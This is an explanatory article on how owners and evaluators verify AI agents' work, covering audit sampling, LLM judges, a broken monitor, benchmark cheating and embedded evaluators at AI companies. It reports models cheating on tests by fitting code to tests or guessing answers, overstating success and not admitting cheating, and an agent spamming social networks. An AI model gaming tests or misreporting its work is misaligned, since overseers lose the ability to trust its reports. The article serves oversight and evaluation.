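Checking a random sample of goals is a good way to estimate how often an agent makes false claims, but it will often miss rare, serious events. If an agent misused a password while working on one of 500 goals, a random sample of 30 would have only a 6% chance of including that goal. The owner should therefore check every goal that involved passwords or large payments, and a random sample of the rest.

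Errors in the auditor's checks also affect the estimate. If the auditor notices only three-quarters of false claims, finding six implies that the sample contained about eight. The estimate then falls from 80 achieved goals to 73.

The auditor has to select a random sample of the agent's work, and the agent must not know in advance which examples will be checked. If the agent supplies 30 examples itself, or learns which 30 the auditor will check, it can put its effort into those. An auditor who depends on the agent's seller for future contracts has a reason to judge doubtful cases in the agent's favor.

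### LLM judges that read every transcript

An LLM judge can read all 100 transcripts for far less than an auditor would charge. This helps catch rare events, which CAISI warns spot checks may miss. But LLM judges can be inaccurate, and those in Advani's study rated false successes as more complete than honest failures.

Judges do better with narrower questions and more information. In OverclaimBench, for example, Smyth and colleagues used ordinary software to compile a list of files from the tool records, so the judge only had to compare each report with that list.

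CAISI used AI models to review whole transcripts for cheating. The researchers first instructed the models to flag too much, for example any internet search. People then read the flagged passages and refined the rules to remove false alarms. The models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. They also had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so the researchers supplied the result. CAISI combined several models' verdicts to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

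Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing a judge's labels with human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the judge's rules. Which errors matter depends on the purpose. A search for agents that deleted a database can tolerate false alarms, since a person can quickly dismiss them, but it must miss as few real cases as possible. A study of how often agents cheat needs to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

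A judge also has to be evaluated, so using one may only shift the problem from the agent to the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior is much easier than carrying out a long task. Their reply is fair when the judge has a specific question and someone has measured its errors, but it is weaker when the judge is asked whether an agent "succeeded".

The UK's AI Security Institute used a judge to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The researchers tested the judge on cases they had identified by hand, but it may have missed others, so they treat its counts as lower limits. Asking the models would have been less reliable, because they did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat and described the behavior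 as wrong less than half the time.

Different checks can also find different faults. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence*, the benchmark's own end-state check flagged 231 of 456 customer-service runs. Adding a program that checked the logs against a set of rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further checks raised it to 407. These flags aren't confirmed faults, but an agent can break a rule and still reach the right end state, and only the rule check looks for that.

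The owner can combine a judge with a random sample of the goals it doesn't flag, which is needed to estimate how many false claims the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 20 of the 100 claimed goals. The auditor checks all 20 and finds 12 false claims, then checks a random 20 of the 80 unflagged goals and finds one. That suggests about four false claims among the 80, and about 16 in total. The estimate of four is rough, since one false claim in a sample of 20 is compatible with anywhere from one to about 19 among the 80.

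### A monitor that received no data

A monitor can be wrong even if the agent has no control over it. *The Agent's Side* describes an agent that ran every 30 minutes, writing software tools and posting on social networks for AI agents. Its operator had a second model assess its output every three hours. This monitor checked a folder where another program was supposed to copy the agent's work, but that program had stopped running. The monitor found the folder empty, concluded that the agent was producing nothing of value, and recommended ending the experiment. It ran another 39 times and kept reporting that nothing was happening.

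Someone eventually looked in the agent's workspace and found software, notes and records of posts. Two of the four answers were strong because the operator had written the check and the agent could not influence it. The weak point was that the data never arrived.

This doesn't confirm the agent's account of its success. By its own count, the agent had eight "validated" capabilities, against a target of five, and 392 engagements on two networks. One network had suspended it for duplicate content after it posted 21 comments in 22 minutes. Its progress tracker recorded no stalls in 119 cycles, although the agent had for a time answered each cycle with only "heartbeat ok", until a person intervened. The files show that the agent was active, but not whether its work was worth anything.

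The operator could have caught the fault by sending a known test file through the same route each day and raising an alarm if the monitor missed it. A monitor also needs separate results for "the agent produced nothing" and "no data arrived". Wang and Qi examined an LLM judge with a similar fault. It gave every set of examples the same score, which a test with a known answer would also have exposed.

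### How closer checks change capability estimates

Reading the transcripts can change benchmark scores a great deal. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was doing so. This definition suits capability estimates because a shortcut the evaluator didn't intend inflates the score either way.

In CAISI's review of older models, successful cheating was fairly rare. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests, and o3 passed two after looking up a newer version of the software. Those cases could raise a score by at most about one percentage point. Loopholes matter more in small benchmarks. In a set of 15 security tasks, each worth almost 7 points, CAISI found several loopholes that more than one model had exploited.

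Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one of 40 hacking puzzles, and none guessed correctly. The guesses didn't affect the scores, but a record of only successful attempts would have left them out. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

Cheating has since made at least one capability estimate almost useless. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

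A few cheated successes matter most on hard tasks, where agents have few successes. If an agent passes 90 of 100 easy tasks, four of them by cheating, removing those four lowers its score from 90% to 86%. If it passes ten of 100 hard tasks, four of them by cheating, its score falls from 10% to 6%, a loss of two-fifths. METR also finds more cheating on its hardest tasks, as Smyth and colleagues noted, so estimates of what the best models can do depend especially on how evaluators count cheating.

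Closer checks can also raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on an earlier version of the airline tasks in tau2-bench, scoring each model by the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

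These figures imply that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The researchers had begun their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the average. But they checked each one by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same faults. The 40% figure is a fair measure of how the agents did on the remaining 25 tasks, but it doesn't show how they would have done on corrected versions of the others.

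The transcripts also showed that customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as they persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores. An airline choosing between them by score would have missed this difference, which could cost it money.

### Grading by experts

Nobody can write a software check that covers everything that matters in work such as a research report or a business plan, so an expert has to read the result. Suppose a shop owner's agent writes a plan for opening a second shop. Software could confirm that the plan includes a budget and that the figures add up. Someone who has opened several shops could also tell whether the rent is realistic and whether the plan leaves out a major cost.

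An expert's check can do well on all four questions. The expert can write down the standard before the agent starts, keep the finished plan where the agent can't edit it, and return only a verdict. The owner can choose an expert who gains nothing from a good score.

Expert grading is expensive, and experts can grade only a few tasks. One organization's standards may not suit another's work. Experts also need more time than the few minutes per answer that evaluators had in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

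A language model is a cheaper grader, but models tend to favor their own output, so the owner should be wary of having the same model do a job and grade it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside researchers can test a released model, but they usually can't see how its developer tested it or what it did inside the company. The law does not fill this gap, because developers write the required reports themselves. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally, and to report on those risks. Developers must follow their own risk management plans, but the laws set no minimum standard for a plan.

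In late 2026, two companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

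The table compares these arrangements with the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
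| METR and Redwood staff at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on site and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts | OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public |

Redactions do less damage if readers know about them. Wijk and colleagues stated at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Under the Anthropic agreement, material that can be redacted includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

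These evaluators can design their own checks, but the company still holds most of the data and decides whether to continue the arrangement. On financial independence, Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR and Redwood's staff took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a sufficient check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

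The objection shows why METR's access is weaker than a bank examiner's, the comparison Anthropic uses, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR's findings are still useful. It had already published unfavorable results about several companies' models, and a company that ended METR's access after a critical report would attract attention. But a public body with a legal right of entry would better address the concern about who holds the data.

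*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that urges Congress to require such reviews, quotes METR's conclusion that regular third-party assessment is among the most valuable steps developers and policymakers can take. METR carries out these assessments and would benefit if others took its advice, which is a reason to want several evaluators and tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of the Anthropic agreement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

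An evaluator's report on how often a model cheats or overstates its work can help the shop's owner decide how much checking to do. She still has to place the test order to find out whether her own agent left out the gift cards.
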